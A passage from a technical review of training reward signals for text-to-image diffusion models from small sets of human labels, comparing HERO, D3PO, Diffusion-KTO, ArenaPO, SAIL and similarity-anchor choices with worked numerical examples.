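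| Image | Label | Score | Predicted chance of "good" | The same after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | best | 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| A | good | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| B | good | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| C | bad | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| D | bad | −2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

After the change, the chance that B beats C is still 73%, and the chance that the evaluator picks the favourite from the three good images is still 63%, so neither loss changes. The classifier loss rises sharply, because the model now predicts that she would probably mark both bad images good.

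Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, sets of candidates or training checkpoints. This matters because many image reward models learn from pairs but then score images one at a time, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes. Suppose a model scores two images for a cat prompt 1 and 0, and two images for a dog prompt 4 and 3. If the average of all four scores is subtracted, both cat images get negative advantages and both dog images get positive ones, even though no label compared a cat with a dog. Normalising separately for each prompt, as Black and colleagues did, removes this offset between prompts. But discarding every image below a fixed score still requires a classifier or some other absolute judgement.

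### One batch as training data

The labels that train HERO's embedding can also train a scalar model. An engineer could apply the Bradley-Terry loss to all 899 comparisons from the example batch of 64 images (880 of good over bad and 19 of best over good).

It would be a mistake to treat them as 899 separate observations. When all scores are equal, each pair contributes one bit to the loss, 899 in total, but the evaluator's clicks contain at most about 68. The loss thus overstates the evidence about thirteen times. Errors multiply as well: marking one bad image good by accident creates 44 false comparisons. Adding the classifier loss to the best-of-set loss,

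$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{best}},$$

uses each click once. The sum has 64 terms for the good-or-bad marks and one for the choice of favourite, and it also fixes the shift.

With either version, as in HERO, the network determines the order of the other 19 good images. The labels also don't determine the gaps between scores. One person's marks in one batch are always consistent, so a flexible network that has ordered the images correctly can always lower the loss further by doubling every score. The gaps therefore depend on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights.

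Disagreement among voters gives the model information about degrees of preference that a single evaluator's batch lacks. If 70% of voters prefer image A to image B, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If 95% prefer A, the difference is 2.94. This difference measures only how many people prefer an image, so one that 70% of people slightly prefer gets the same lead as one that 70% love and 30% hate.

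The evaluator can also test a scalar model's finer grades directly. After training, she picks her favourite from each of eight new batches of 20 good images. A model with no information about differences among good images would have a 5% chance of ranking her favourite first in each batch. It would have only about a 0.6% chance of doing so in three or more of the eight, so even eight clicks could show whether the grades reflect her taste.

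### Reward models trained on large datasets

PickScore, which Hiranaka and colleagues compared with HERO as a reward for DDPO, is an early general image reward model. It started from CLIP, a network that maps pictures and text into the same embedding space. An older measure, CLIPScore, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the image. PickScore's developers instead fine-tuned CLIP on users' choices between images, according to *HPSv3++* (2026). ImageReward's developers fine-tuned BLIP, another image-and-text network, on human annotations. The first two versions of HPS also built on CLIP, while HPSv3 replaced it with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

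*HPSv3++* describes a successor to HPSv3 and a dataset of about 212,000 human-labelled pairs. The image generator Qwen-Image produced six pictures for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared pairs of these pictures twice, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for how good they looked. Both pictures in a pair come from the same generator, as they do in reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs are compared only with each other. On labelled pairs, the reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

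On pairs held out from training, the new model agreed with the annotators 88.1% of the time on following the text and 79.1% on looks. On HPDv3, the dataset of the older model HPSv3, it reached 86.7%, 9.8 points higher than HPSv3. But the figures for the new dataset are probably too high. Annotators labelled 145,000 pairs for text and 164,000 for looks, and an automatic filter then removed about 34% and 29% of them, respectively. It discarded a pair when HPSv3 and a second model both disagreed with the annotator. Many of those labels may have been careless, but some may have been sincere preferences that are hard for models to predict, and the test set excludes them.

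Ban and colleagues used the largest dataset, about 5 million usable votes on images from more than 100 generators. Visitors to Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing models, cast the votes between April 2025 and June 2026. The researchers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, added a single linear layer to the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B, and trained the result with the Bradley-Terry loss in one pass over the data.

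They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev with this reward model and others, and its Arena rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. That 69-point gain means the tuned model beats the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, gained 20 points, or about a 53% win rate. Voters did not know which model had made which image, so this is good evidence that a reward can improve images for many users and prompts at once. It doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because the training also used automatic checklists of what each prompt asked for and detectors for reward hacking, in which the generator exploits flaws in the reward. The test also favoured the method somewhat, since votes from the same website were used both to train the reward model and to judge the results.

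A reward model may need retraining as image models change. HPSv3's scores had a standard deviation of 3.53 within a group of images from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 2.79 for images from Qwen-Image, which was missing from HPSv3's training data. After training on the new labels, the spread for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while the spread for Stable Diffusion hardly changed. *HPSv3++* interprets a narrow spread as a sign that a reward model is unfamiliar with the images. If that is right, each new generation of image models will require paying for new labels.

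### Small heads on frozen features

Someone with 500 labels could avoid most of that bill by starting from a network that already represents images well. Write $h(x,c)$ for the features that a pretrained model computes from an image and prompt. The engineer freezes that model and trains only a linear head, a list of weights $w$:

$$r(x,c) = w^\top h(x,c).$$

Li and colleagues trained such heads on Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models. The smallest head has 2,048 weights, compared with about 28 million in HERO's network. With frozen features, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and a fixed penalty on large weights makes the best solution unique. The labels, features and penalty therefore determine every score, including the order of two good images. Whether the evaluator would agree with that order depends on how well the pretrained features capture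 what she cares about.

The researchers trained the head without human preference labels. They took image captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as the colour of a fence, and the head learned to score the original above the altered copy. After training, the head on the largest model agreed with human labels in 72.4% of cases on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of text answers to questions about images. GPT-4o scored 65.8%. The two were roughly level on two other tests. The researchers used labelled data only to choose which layer of the frozen network to read. On one of the models, a middle layer beat the last one by 5.8 points.

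Ordinary preference pairs were harder to learn from than altered captions. When Li and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset labeled by AI models, the frozen head did 3 to 4 points worse than it had with altered captions. Training the whole network on the same pairs raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. An altered caption differs from the original in one fact, but two answers or two images usually differ in many ways, and a linear head may not be able to find the difference that mattered to the judge.

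Their experiment with generated images is closer to HERO's setting. Qwen-Image produced 12 images for each prompt, and an object detector checked whether they contained the right objects in the right number, colour and position. A head trained on 3,000 pairs of correct and incorrect images chose one image for each of 160 new prompts. Random choice succeeded 76.5% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have reached 95.6%. The head gained 5.4 points over random choice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.3, while CLIP without this training gained 3.0. Training on a few thousand labels therefore helped, but it achieved little more than a quarter of the possible gain, on a task simpler than judging taste.

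The study also weakens the argument from held-out tests. Two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the same benchmark, yet differed by 6.4 points in spotting false statements about images. Another head, trained on a captioning model's own correct and incorrect outputs, did worse on VL-RewardBench than the heads trained on altered captions but was better at choosing among that model's captions. A held-out test is therefore most useful when its examples come from the generator whose outputs the reward model will score, as they do with online feedback like HERO's.

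Engineers can also adapt a pretrained network slightly instead of freezing it. Sidahmed and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to turn a language model into a reward model by training less than 0.1% of its parameters. On held-out judgements of harmlessness, the adapted model scored 78.7% and a fully trained one scored 76.6%. On helpfulness, the scores were 82.2% and 83.2%. This shows that a reward model can work with few trainable weights, but not that it can work with few labels, because both versions were trained on the same datasets.

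Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, tested the number of labels directly, on simulated robot arms that open doors, push buttons and so on. Their method, ROVED, puts similarity scores to work inside a reward-model pipeline:

1. A frozen embedding with small trainable layers on top scores each camera image by its cosine similarity to a description of the task, such as "open the door".
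2. The program adds up the scores over two short stretches of behaviour and labels the higher total as preferred.
3. A separate reward model trains on these automatic labels. Pairs whose labels look doubtful go to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large AI model.
4. The oracle's answers correct the reward model and also train the small layers on the embedding, through the Bradley-Terry loss.

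On most of the eight tasks, ROVED matched a standard method with half as many oracle answers. On three harder tasks, it needed between 63.5% and 80% fewer. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the adapted embedding on a related task, as few as 2,500 answers achieved what otherwise took 25,000. The gains depended on continued correction. When the embedding's layers were fixed, success rose at first and then fell. But 2,500 answers is several times as many as HERO's evaluator gives, and Ghosh and colleagues describe no human labellers in their experiments. Some experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. The reduction might be smaller with people who get tired or change their minds.

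Small datasets suit medical imaging because specialists' time is expensive. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of 20 skin conditions. An experienced dermatologist designed five yes-or-no criteria for each condition, covering features such as the location and colour of the lesion. GPT-4o then used these criteria to label 1,024 pairs of generated images. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, with squared error in place of the classifier loss, and to run direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred images more likely and rejected ones less likely without a reward model.

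Medical experts then judged 200 images from each method. Before the feedback, 18.5% of images met at least three of the five criteria. That share rose to 38.9% with the reward model and 55.5% with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO has an advantage when feedback is scarce because it skips fitting a reward model.

The labels may have contributed to the gap. An image that met four criteria got a 1 if its partner also met four, but a 0 if its partner met all five. Such labels make sense for comparisons, but they give contradictory scores to equally good images when a reward model sees one image at a time, and Wang and colleagues appear to have trained theirs on them. Marking each image good or bad on its own, as HERO's evaluator does, avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which pathologists themselves checked synthetic bone marrow images and the researchers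 trained a reward function on the yes-or-no answers, so the approach is feasible with human experts.

*GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs of text answers, using comparisons that the paper describes as human. It has no separate reward model or small head. Instead, the language model writes up to five reasoned answers to each question, and a formula scores them by the model's uncertainty, favouring answers that weigh several options on the way but end confidently. These scores serve as the rewards. The human labels record only which of two answers was better, so the finer grades come from the model's confidence.

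When Zhao and colleagues asked the resulting model to choose between pairs of answers, its choices matched the reference preferences 75.7% of the time, averaged over three tests. A model they fine-tuned using a conventional reward model, trained on the same 3,000 pairs, scored 60.0%, and DPO scored 64.4%. With only 500 pairs, the reward-model approach scored about 55%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. On a medical test, it outperformed DPO by 72.5% to 70.1% according to their table, but their text swaps the two figures. The labels also came from "experts or heuristic signals".

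These results are evidence against training a conventional reward model on a few thousand comparisons, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, which measure the language model's choices after reinforcement learning and not the reward model's accuracy. A reward model that ranked answers well could still have led to 60.0% if the reinforcement learning worked poorly.

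## The case for using the labels as they are, and whether grading adds information

Someone with a few hundred labels can also train without a reward model or a similarity score. The evaluator has already labeled the images good or bad, and the training algorithm can use those labels as rewards of 1 and 0.

The average of that reward has a plain meaning, because it is the probability that she marks an image good:

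$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = P(\text{she marks } x \text{ good}).$$

Raising the reward therefore means raising the success rate, which is also the result that Hiranaka and colleagues report. A graded score changes the goal. Suppose one model draws good images 90% of the time, with a similarity of 0.6 to the favourite, and another does so 80% of the time, with a similarity of 0.9. If bad images score 0.1 for both models, the average rewards are 0.55 and 0.74. The graded reward favours the second model, although the evaluator rejects twice as many of its images and never said that closeness to the favourite makes up for the extra failures.

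A binary reward gives two good images the same score, so it can't rank them in the wrong order. It adds no scale beyond the evaluator's labels and requires no anchor.

A reward that represents the goal poorly can still help the algorithm reach it. The algorithm processes only 64 images at a time, so its updates are noisy. Graded rewards might reduce that noise, even if the evaluator doesn't care about the finer differences.

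### D3PO: training on pairs without a reward

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents D3PO, a method that adapts DPO to diffusion models and uses no reward model.

DPO relies on a fact about models that maximise a reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. For such a model, the difference in reward between two outputs follows from the model's own probabilities:

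$$r(x^w) - r(x^l) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}.$$

Here $x^w$ is the preferred output and $x^l$ the rejected one. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that trains the generator directly.

A diffusion model makes an image in 20 to 50 steps, and applying DPO to the whole path would mean storing gradients for all of them. Yang and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. D3PO therefore works one step at a time:

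1. The model generates several images from the same prompt and the same initial noise, and the program stores the latents from every step.
2. A person judges the finished images.
3. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected image, the program assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the other.
4. For each step $t$, it lowers the loss

$$L_t = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1} \mid x^w_t, c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1} \mid x^l_t, c)}\right).$$

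5. When people supply the labels, the updated model becomes the reference model for the next round.

With 20 steps, one judgement produces 20 training terms but still contains at most one bit of information. The assumption in step 3 will also often be false, for example when a hand goes wrong only at the end.

The derivation also has a gap, because Yang and colleagues' formula for the best policy omits the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. In ordinary DPO that constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two outputs. In D3PO it also depends on the current noisy latent, so it cancels at the first step, where both images start from the same noise, but generally not at later steps, where the latents differ. The loss still makes preferred steps more likely and rejected ones less likely, but the gap weakens the paper's claim that D3PO is equivalent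 to learning the best reward model and then training on it.

When D3PO pairs every good image with every bad one, it starts each round by moving the model in the same direction as DDPO with binary rewards, despite their different formulas. At the start of a round the model equals its reference, so every pair pushes the preferred image up and the rejected one down with equal force. In the five-image example used earlier, which has three good images and two bad ones, each good image gets two pushes up and each bad image gets three pushes down. DDPO's binary advantages, +0.82 and −1.22, have the same ratio of 2 to 3. The ratios match for any mix of good and bad images.

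The forces on different pairs separate as the round goes on. If a step towards the good image has become 10% more likely and the matching step towards the bad image 10% less likely, then with $\beta = 1$ the force on that pair falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore have less influence on training. This is also a kind of grading, but it depends on the model's progress and doesn't measure how much the evaluator likes an image.

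Yang and colleagues also measured how much a method loses by ignoring the size of a reward, using automatic rewards like those of Black and colleagues. D3PO used only which of two images scored higher, while DDPO and two other methods used the scores themselves. After 400 rounds of 80 images, with five seeds, D3PO's results were nearly as good as the other methods'.

This is good evidence for coarse labels, because the finer scores in this test were correct by definition and still made little difference. But the test used 32,000 images (400 rounds of 80), and an algorithm can recover much of the underlying scale from so many comparisons. The comparisons could also rank one image above another when an evaluator would call both good. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens with 512 good-or-bad marks.

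### Diffusion-KTO: likes and dislikes without pairs

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a like or a dislike for each image, so evaluators can mark images one at a time instead of comparing pairs. The model's score for an image is how much more likely the image has become since training began. A utility function turns this score into a benefit, and training raises the score of liked images and lowers that of disliked ones. Lamba and colleagues compare the loss to logistic regression and report that the method outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO for diffusion models.

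The researchers tried several utility functions. The function's shape determines how much a further gain counts for an image the model already favours, and the people who clicked "like" did not choose that shape. D3PO's $\beta$ is a similar choice. So direct methods still use some scales that someone else picked, but these scales treat all liked images alike at the start, whereas HERO's similarity scores separate them from the first update.

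Lamba and colleagues point out that direct training leaves no reward model to misspecify, but also none to reuse.

### Correcting hands with 5,000 labels or 1,152

Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with D3PO only on the hand task, where they copied Yang and colleagues' set-up. D3PO used 1,000 images in each of five rounds.

| | D3PO | HERO |
|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 5,000 | 1,152 |
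| Favourites picked | 0 | 9 |
| Total, counting each favourite as 20 labels | 5,000 | 1,332 |
| Labelling time | about 42 minutes | about 11 minutes |
| Normal hands after training | 33.3% | 34.2% |

The times assume that D3PO's evaluators, whom nobody timed, worked as fast as HERO's. On the adjusted total, D3PO needed 3.75 times as many labels as HERO, slightly less than the factor of four in the paper's abstract.

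The two success rates are about equal. HERO's figure averages eight runs of 128 test images each, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. In both cases, about two-thirds of the hands still came out wrong.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's result from Yang and colleagues instead of running D3PO themselves, so different people judged the two sets of hands and may have disagreed about whether a slightly off hand counted as "normal". Yang and colleagues' main text plots the success rate as a curve without printing the number, and the ratio depends on which point on the curve is used. On a related task with anime characters, D3PO's error rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off. If the hand results did the same, D3PO may have got most of its improvement from far fewer than 5,000 labels.

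Even if the saving is real, it can't be credited to grading, because HERO also used the favourites, a different training algorithm and starting noise from earlier good images, while D3PO used ordinary noise. The task shows that HERO as a whole uses labels efficiently. Testing whether the graded score contributes requires changing only the reward.

### The same five images under three rewards

The five-image example shows how such a change affects an update. The table gives the advantages for a plain binary reward, a binary reward with a bonus for the favourite, and a reward for similarity to the favourite.

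| Image | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | +0.82 | +1.60 | +1.00 |
| A (good) | +0.82 | +0.27 | +0.82 |
| B (good) | +0.82 | +0.27 | +0.26 |
| C (bad) | −1.22 | −1.07 | −0.30 |
| D (bad) | −1.22 | −1.07 | −1.78 |

The split between good and bad accounts for 72% of the variance in the similarity scores, and the order within the two groups accounts for the other 28%. The graded update therefore points mostly in the same direction as the binary one, and the dispute is about the part that differs.

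Grading might help even if the network's scores don't reflect the evaluator's finer taste. People are least consistent about borderline images. Suppose the evaluator would mark B bad on a second look. With binary rewards, B's advantage would change from +0.82 to −0.82. If the retrained network then gave B a similarity of 0.3, the same as C's, its graded advantage would change only from +0.26 to −0.19. Small advantages for doubtful images make the update less sensitive to careless clicks. This works only if the images in the middle of the scale are the ones she is unsure about.

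These figures also assume that the program normalises the rewards, which Hiranaka and colleagues never mention. If it doesn't, bad images affect the update only under the graded reward, where D's score of −0.5 still pushes the model away from it. Comparing the two rewards would then test grading and the use of negative examples together.

### 78% with binary rewards, 91% with graded ones

Hiranaka and colleagues tested a binary version of HERO on the prompt for a narcissus and its reflection. It gave a reward of 1 to good images, including the favourite, and 0 to all others. Each version trained on 512 labels and produced 200 images for evaluation. The original Stable Diffusion succeeded 40% of the time, the binary version 78% and full HERO 91%.

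The binary version thus achieved about three-quarters of HERO's improvement. The remaining 13 points are too many to blame on the choice of test images. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{200}} \approx 0.036,$$

so the gap is about 3.7 standard errors.

This calculation covers only the chance variation in drawing 200 images from two finished models. Training results also vary, because another run would start from different noise and the evaluator would pick different favourites. Hiranaka and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison. In their main experiments, HERO's success rate on the prompt "photo of one blue rose in a vase" had a standard deviation of 11.5 points across three runs. If single runs on the narcissus prompt varied as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of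 about 16 points, and a gap of 13 points would not be unusual.

HERO's three runs on the narcissus prompt varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This is reassuring, but the small spread is partly luck, because each run had only 64 test images. At a 91% success rate, that sample size should produce a standard deviation of about 3.6 points even if all three models were identical. These runs also don't show how much the binary version varies.

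A lack of variation in the labels doesn't explain the gap. Even at a 91% success rate, only about 0.2% of batches of 64 would contain nothing but good images.

Two other graded rewards in the same set of tests scored within about one standard error of the binary reward's 78%. Similarity to the average of the good images reached 82%, and a similar score without the trained embedding reached 76%. So graded scores as such did not clearly beat binary ones, and the only clear gain came from similarity to the favourite.

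Some or all of the 13-point difference may therefore come from the evaluator's extra click to pick a favourite, rather than from grading the other 63 images. Both versions probably used the favourite to choose starting noises, since Hiranaka and colleagues describe replacing only the reward. But the binary reward treated the favourite like any other good image, while the graded reward always ranked it highest.

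A binary reward with a bonus for the favourite, as in the middle column of the table above, would test this. It uses all the labels and no embedding. If it also reached about 91%, the grading would be unnecessary. The result might depend on the size of the bonus, so the test should include several sizes.

Another control would shuffle the similarity scores among the good images other than the favourite, and separately among the bad ones, before each update. This would preserve the spread of rewards, the favourite and nearly always the split between good and bad, but make the order within each group meaningless. If success fell, the original order must have helped.

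Neither control shows whether the order matches the evaluator's taste. To test that, she would have to compare good images herself. A full ranking of 20 images takes at least 61 yes-or-no comparisons, but a sample of pairs is enough. After training, she could choose the image she prefers in each of 100 pairs of good images, with both images in a pair drawn from the same batch. If the scores are unrelated to her preferences, they will agree with her 50 times, give or take five. Agreement in 65 cases would be good evidence that the scores reflect preferences she didn't record in her labels. Hiranaka and colleagues report no such test, so their suggestion that the scores capture her finer taste remains a conjecture.

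The narcissus prompt may also be an unusual test of the benefits of grading, because a much cruder use of human choices did well on it. DreamBooth fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, here the four that the evaluator liked best in the first batch. It averaged 85.4% on this task, against HERO's 91.2%, and reached 95% in a separate test of prompt wordings. On the blue rose it scored 47.9%, against HERO's 80.7%. Repeating the binary comparison on the blue rose would show whether grading helps on a task where fine-tuning on a few good images works poorly.

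### Finer grades from outside the labels

Other researchers have also turned coarse labels into finer ones, and their experiments are larger. In most of these experiments, the extra detail comes from a source that HERO doesn't have.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of reward for language models that solve mathematics problems. Its method is called HERO, like the image method, but the two are unrelated. A program checks each answer and gives it 1 or 0. A separate reward model, already trained on mathematics, then ranks the answers within each group. The combined reward keeps wrong answers in a narrow band around 0 and right answers in a narrow band around 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one.

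They trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers and tested it on other problems.

| Reward | Problems with easily checked answers | Problems with answers that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker only (1 or 0) | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Hybrid | 62.0% | 66.3% |

The reward model alone did worse than the plain binary reward, but it helped when used only to refine that reward. Some of the gain comes from the hybrid method also giving more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, the result on easily checked answers was 60.8%.

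Grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones. That makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong answer may contain a single slip and another may be nonsense. The checker can also give a correct answer zero. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best rule-based checker that Tao and colleagues examined failed to recognise about 32% of the correct answers, often because of their format. A reward model can restore some of the credit those answers lost. An evaluator who marks an image bad may be careless, but there is no official answer for her mark to miss, so a second source has less to correct.

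The hybrid design would fit the image method easily. With bands of 0.05 on either side of 0 and 1, the five images would get advantages of +0.90, +0.85, +0.70, −1.12 and −1.32. B would count almost as much as the other good images, and C would count as a clear failure. The program would keep the order that the embedding suggests, but that order would have less effect on the advantages. The design would also avoid penalising a good image merely because most others look more like the favourite.

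Even correct grades don't always help. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), researchers trained language models to put the parts of a document back in order. One reward gave partial credit for partly correct orders, and the other gave 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else. The two rewards worked about equally well on one Llama model, but the binary reward was much worse on a Qwen model. The researchers suspect that rewards of 1 were too rare and made training unstable. Rewards of 1 would not be that rare with an evaluator who likes 40% of the images in the first batch.

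Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained heads on frozen features, grade pairs of images without looking at them. Their method, ArenaPO, which they present in *Arena as Offline Reward*, uses public datasets that record which generator made each image. From all the pairs together, it estimates the strength of each generator as a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. If $m$ is the winner's mean minus the loser's and $s = \sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2}$, the expected difference in quality, given that the winner won, is

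$$Q = m + s\,\frac{\phi(m/s)}{\Phi(m/s)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A strong generator's win over a much weaker one gets a gap of 4.80 in one of their examples, while an upset win by a weak generator gets 0.32. The training loss then asks for a larger margin where the gap is larger.

The gap is the same every time generator A beats generator B. When the weaker generator wins, the gap is small even if its image was far better. The grades therefore contain information about generators but none about how images from the same generator differ. They would be no use to HERO's evaluator, because all the images in each of its batches come from one model.

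ArenaPO's experiments include the kind of control missing for HERO. Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the estimated gaps with a single fixed margin for all pairs. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three automatic measures. The version without a margin is ordinary DPO for diffusion models.

| Margin | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
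| Fixed at 1 | 0.2168 | 0.2830 | 0.63 |
| Fixed at 2 | 0.2174 | 0.2836 | 0.64 |
| Fixed at 3 | 0.2171 | 0.2833 | 0.65 |
| ArenaPO's estimated gaps | 0.2184 | 0.2842 | 0.69 |

The best fixed margin accounts for 81% of ArenaPO's gain over ordinary DPO on PickScore, 94% on HPS v2 and 92% on ImageReward. Most of the benefit came from having a margin, and the grading added a little more. This seems to contradict the ArenaPO paper's conclusion that a uniform margin brings only limited improvements. Without the fixed-margin runs, a reader would have attributed the whole gain to finer preferences. HERO's 13-point gain could be misattributed in the same way.

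He, Fu and colleagues (2026) get additional labels from the generator itself. Their method, *SAIL*, starts with 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of a public dataset of 851,293 pairs, and trains Stable Diffusion on them with DPO. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The model generates eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
2. The program adds noise to each image, and both the tuned model and a fixed reference version predict that noise. An image's score is the amount by which the tuned model's error is smaller, averaged over ten random draws.
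3. The images with the highest and lowest scores form a new pair.
4. The model trains on a mixture of new pairs and human ones.

The score in step 2 is a graded reward that the program derives entirely from binary choices and the generator's existing knowledge. After three rounds, ImageReward had risen from 0.07 to 0.23, compared with 0.21 for ordinary DPO on the full dataset. PickScore reached 21.00, below the 21.07 from the full dataset, which is an exception to He and colleagues' claim that SAIL consistently outperforms earlier methods.

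*SAIL* shows that a generator can extend human labels to new prompts, at least according to automatic measures. When the second round used human pairs, PickScore rose from 20.89 to 20.95. Without them, it fell to 20.86, and the other measures rose by less. He and colleagues found that without human pairs the model also became overconfident and judged new pairs less accurately, and images from different starting noises began to look alike.

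## Which anchor to measure similarity from

Only one of the graded rewards that Hiranaka and colleagues tried, similarity to the favourite image, clearly beat the binary reward. The choice of anchor may therefore matter more than whether the reward is graded.

An anchor can do two jobs. In the triplet loss, it affects which outputs the network learns to treat as alike. When the program computes rewards, it is the point of zero distance. With $a$ for the training anchor, $b$ for the reward anchor and $e$ for an output's embedding (and leaving out the projection head), the two jobs are

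$$L_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \cos(a, e_-) - \cos(a, e_+) + \alpha\right)\right], \qquad r_b(x) = \cos(e, b).$$

HERO uses the favourite for both anchors, $a$ and $b$, but they can differ. A poor reward anchor is more dangerous than a poor training anchor, which does limited harm because the network can move the outputs to suit it. The program applies the reward anchor after the embedding has trained, and nothing later corrects it.

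### Six ways to choose the anchor

In the table, every output's embedding has length 1. $e_*$ is the favourite's embedding, $G$ is the set of good outputs, and $m_G$ and $m_B$ are the average embeddings of the good and bad outputs.

| Anchor | Score of an output with embedding $e$ |
|---|---|
| Single best output | $\cos(e, e_*)$ |
| Centroid of the good outputs | $\cos(e, m_G)$ |
| Nearest good output | $\max_{i \in G} \cos(e, e_i)$ |
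| Good centroid minus bad centroid | $\cos(e, m_G - \gamma m_B)$ |
| Latent learned from the preferred set | $\cos(e, z_p)$, where a network computes $z_p$ from the whole set |
| Ideal point | $-\lVert e - a \rVert^2$, where $a$ is inferred from comparisons |

If the evaluator has already labelled a batch, the nearest-good rule gives every good output in it a score of exactly 1, because each is its own nearest good output. Only the bad outputs get graded scores. Leaving each output out of its own comparison grades the good ones too, but it gives a low score to a good output that is unlike the other good ones.

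Subtracting the bad centroid comes from document search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, credit Rocchio with founding this field, which they call relevance feedback. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who generated images of skin conditions.) A user marks some search results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and Rocchio's rule moves the query $q$ towards the first group and away from the second:

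$$q' = q + \beta\, m_G - \gamma\, m_B.$$

The table's version drops the original query. A text-to-image system could keep it as an embedding of the prompt, which the program could still use if the two averages cancelled out.

### When the evaluator likes two kinds of picture

For the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window", one evaluator in Hiranaka and colleagues' study preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. Suppose a third evaluator likes both, with the green picture as her favourite, but rejects pictures that mix snow and summer grass. In two dimensions, the green picture could be at (1, 0), the snowy one at (0, 1) and the mixed one at (0.7, 0.7).

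| Reward anchor | Green (favourite) | Snowy (good) | Muddled (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Centroid of the good pictures | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Nearest good picture | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Good centroid minus half the bad one | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Good centroid minus the whole bad one | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.0 |

The centroid does worst because it lies halfway between the two kinds of good picture, where the bad picture is, so the bad picture gets the highest possible score. The favourite fails only for the snowy picture, but the effect on the update is large. After normalisation, the advantages are +1.03 for green, −1.36 for snowy and +0.33 for muddled, so the model would become less likely to draw the snowy picture, which the evaluator likes, and more likely to draw the muddled one, which she rejected. The nearest-good rule gets all three right.

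Subtracting half of the bad centroid changes nothing here, because the result still points in the same direction. Subtracting all of it ranks the pictures correctly, but only because the anchor has moved to (−0.2, −0.2), on the far side of the origin from all three. A picture at (−0.7, −0.7), which resembles nothing the evaluator has liked, would score 1.

Subtraction has a different problem when the liked outputs lie between the disliked ones. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who likes medium brightness, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rejects both 0.1 and 0.9. The liked and disliked averages are both 0.5, so their difference is zero although the preference is clear. The researchers call this a cancellation effect. They instead measure how far each image lies from a preference centre, the weighted average of everything the user has liked so far, and compare the disliked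 images' average distance with that of the liked ones.

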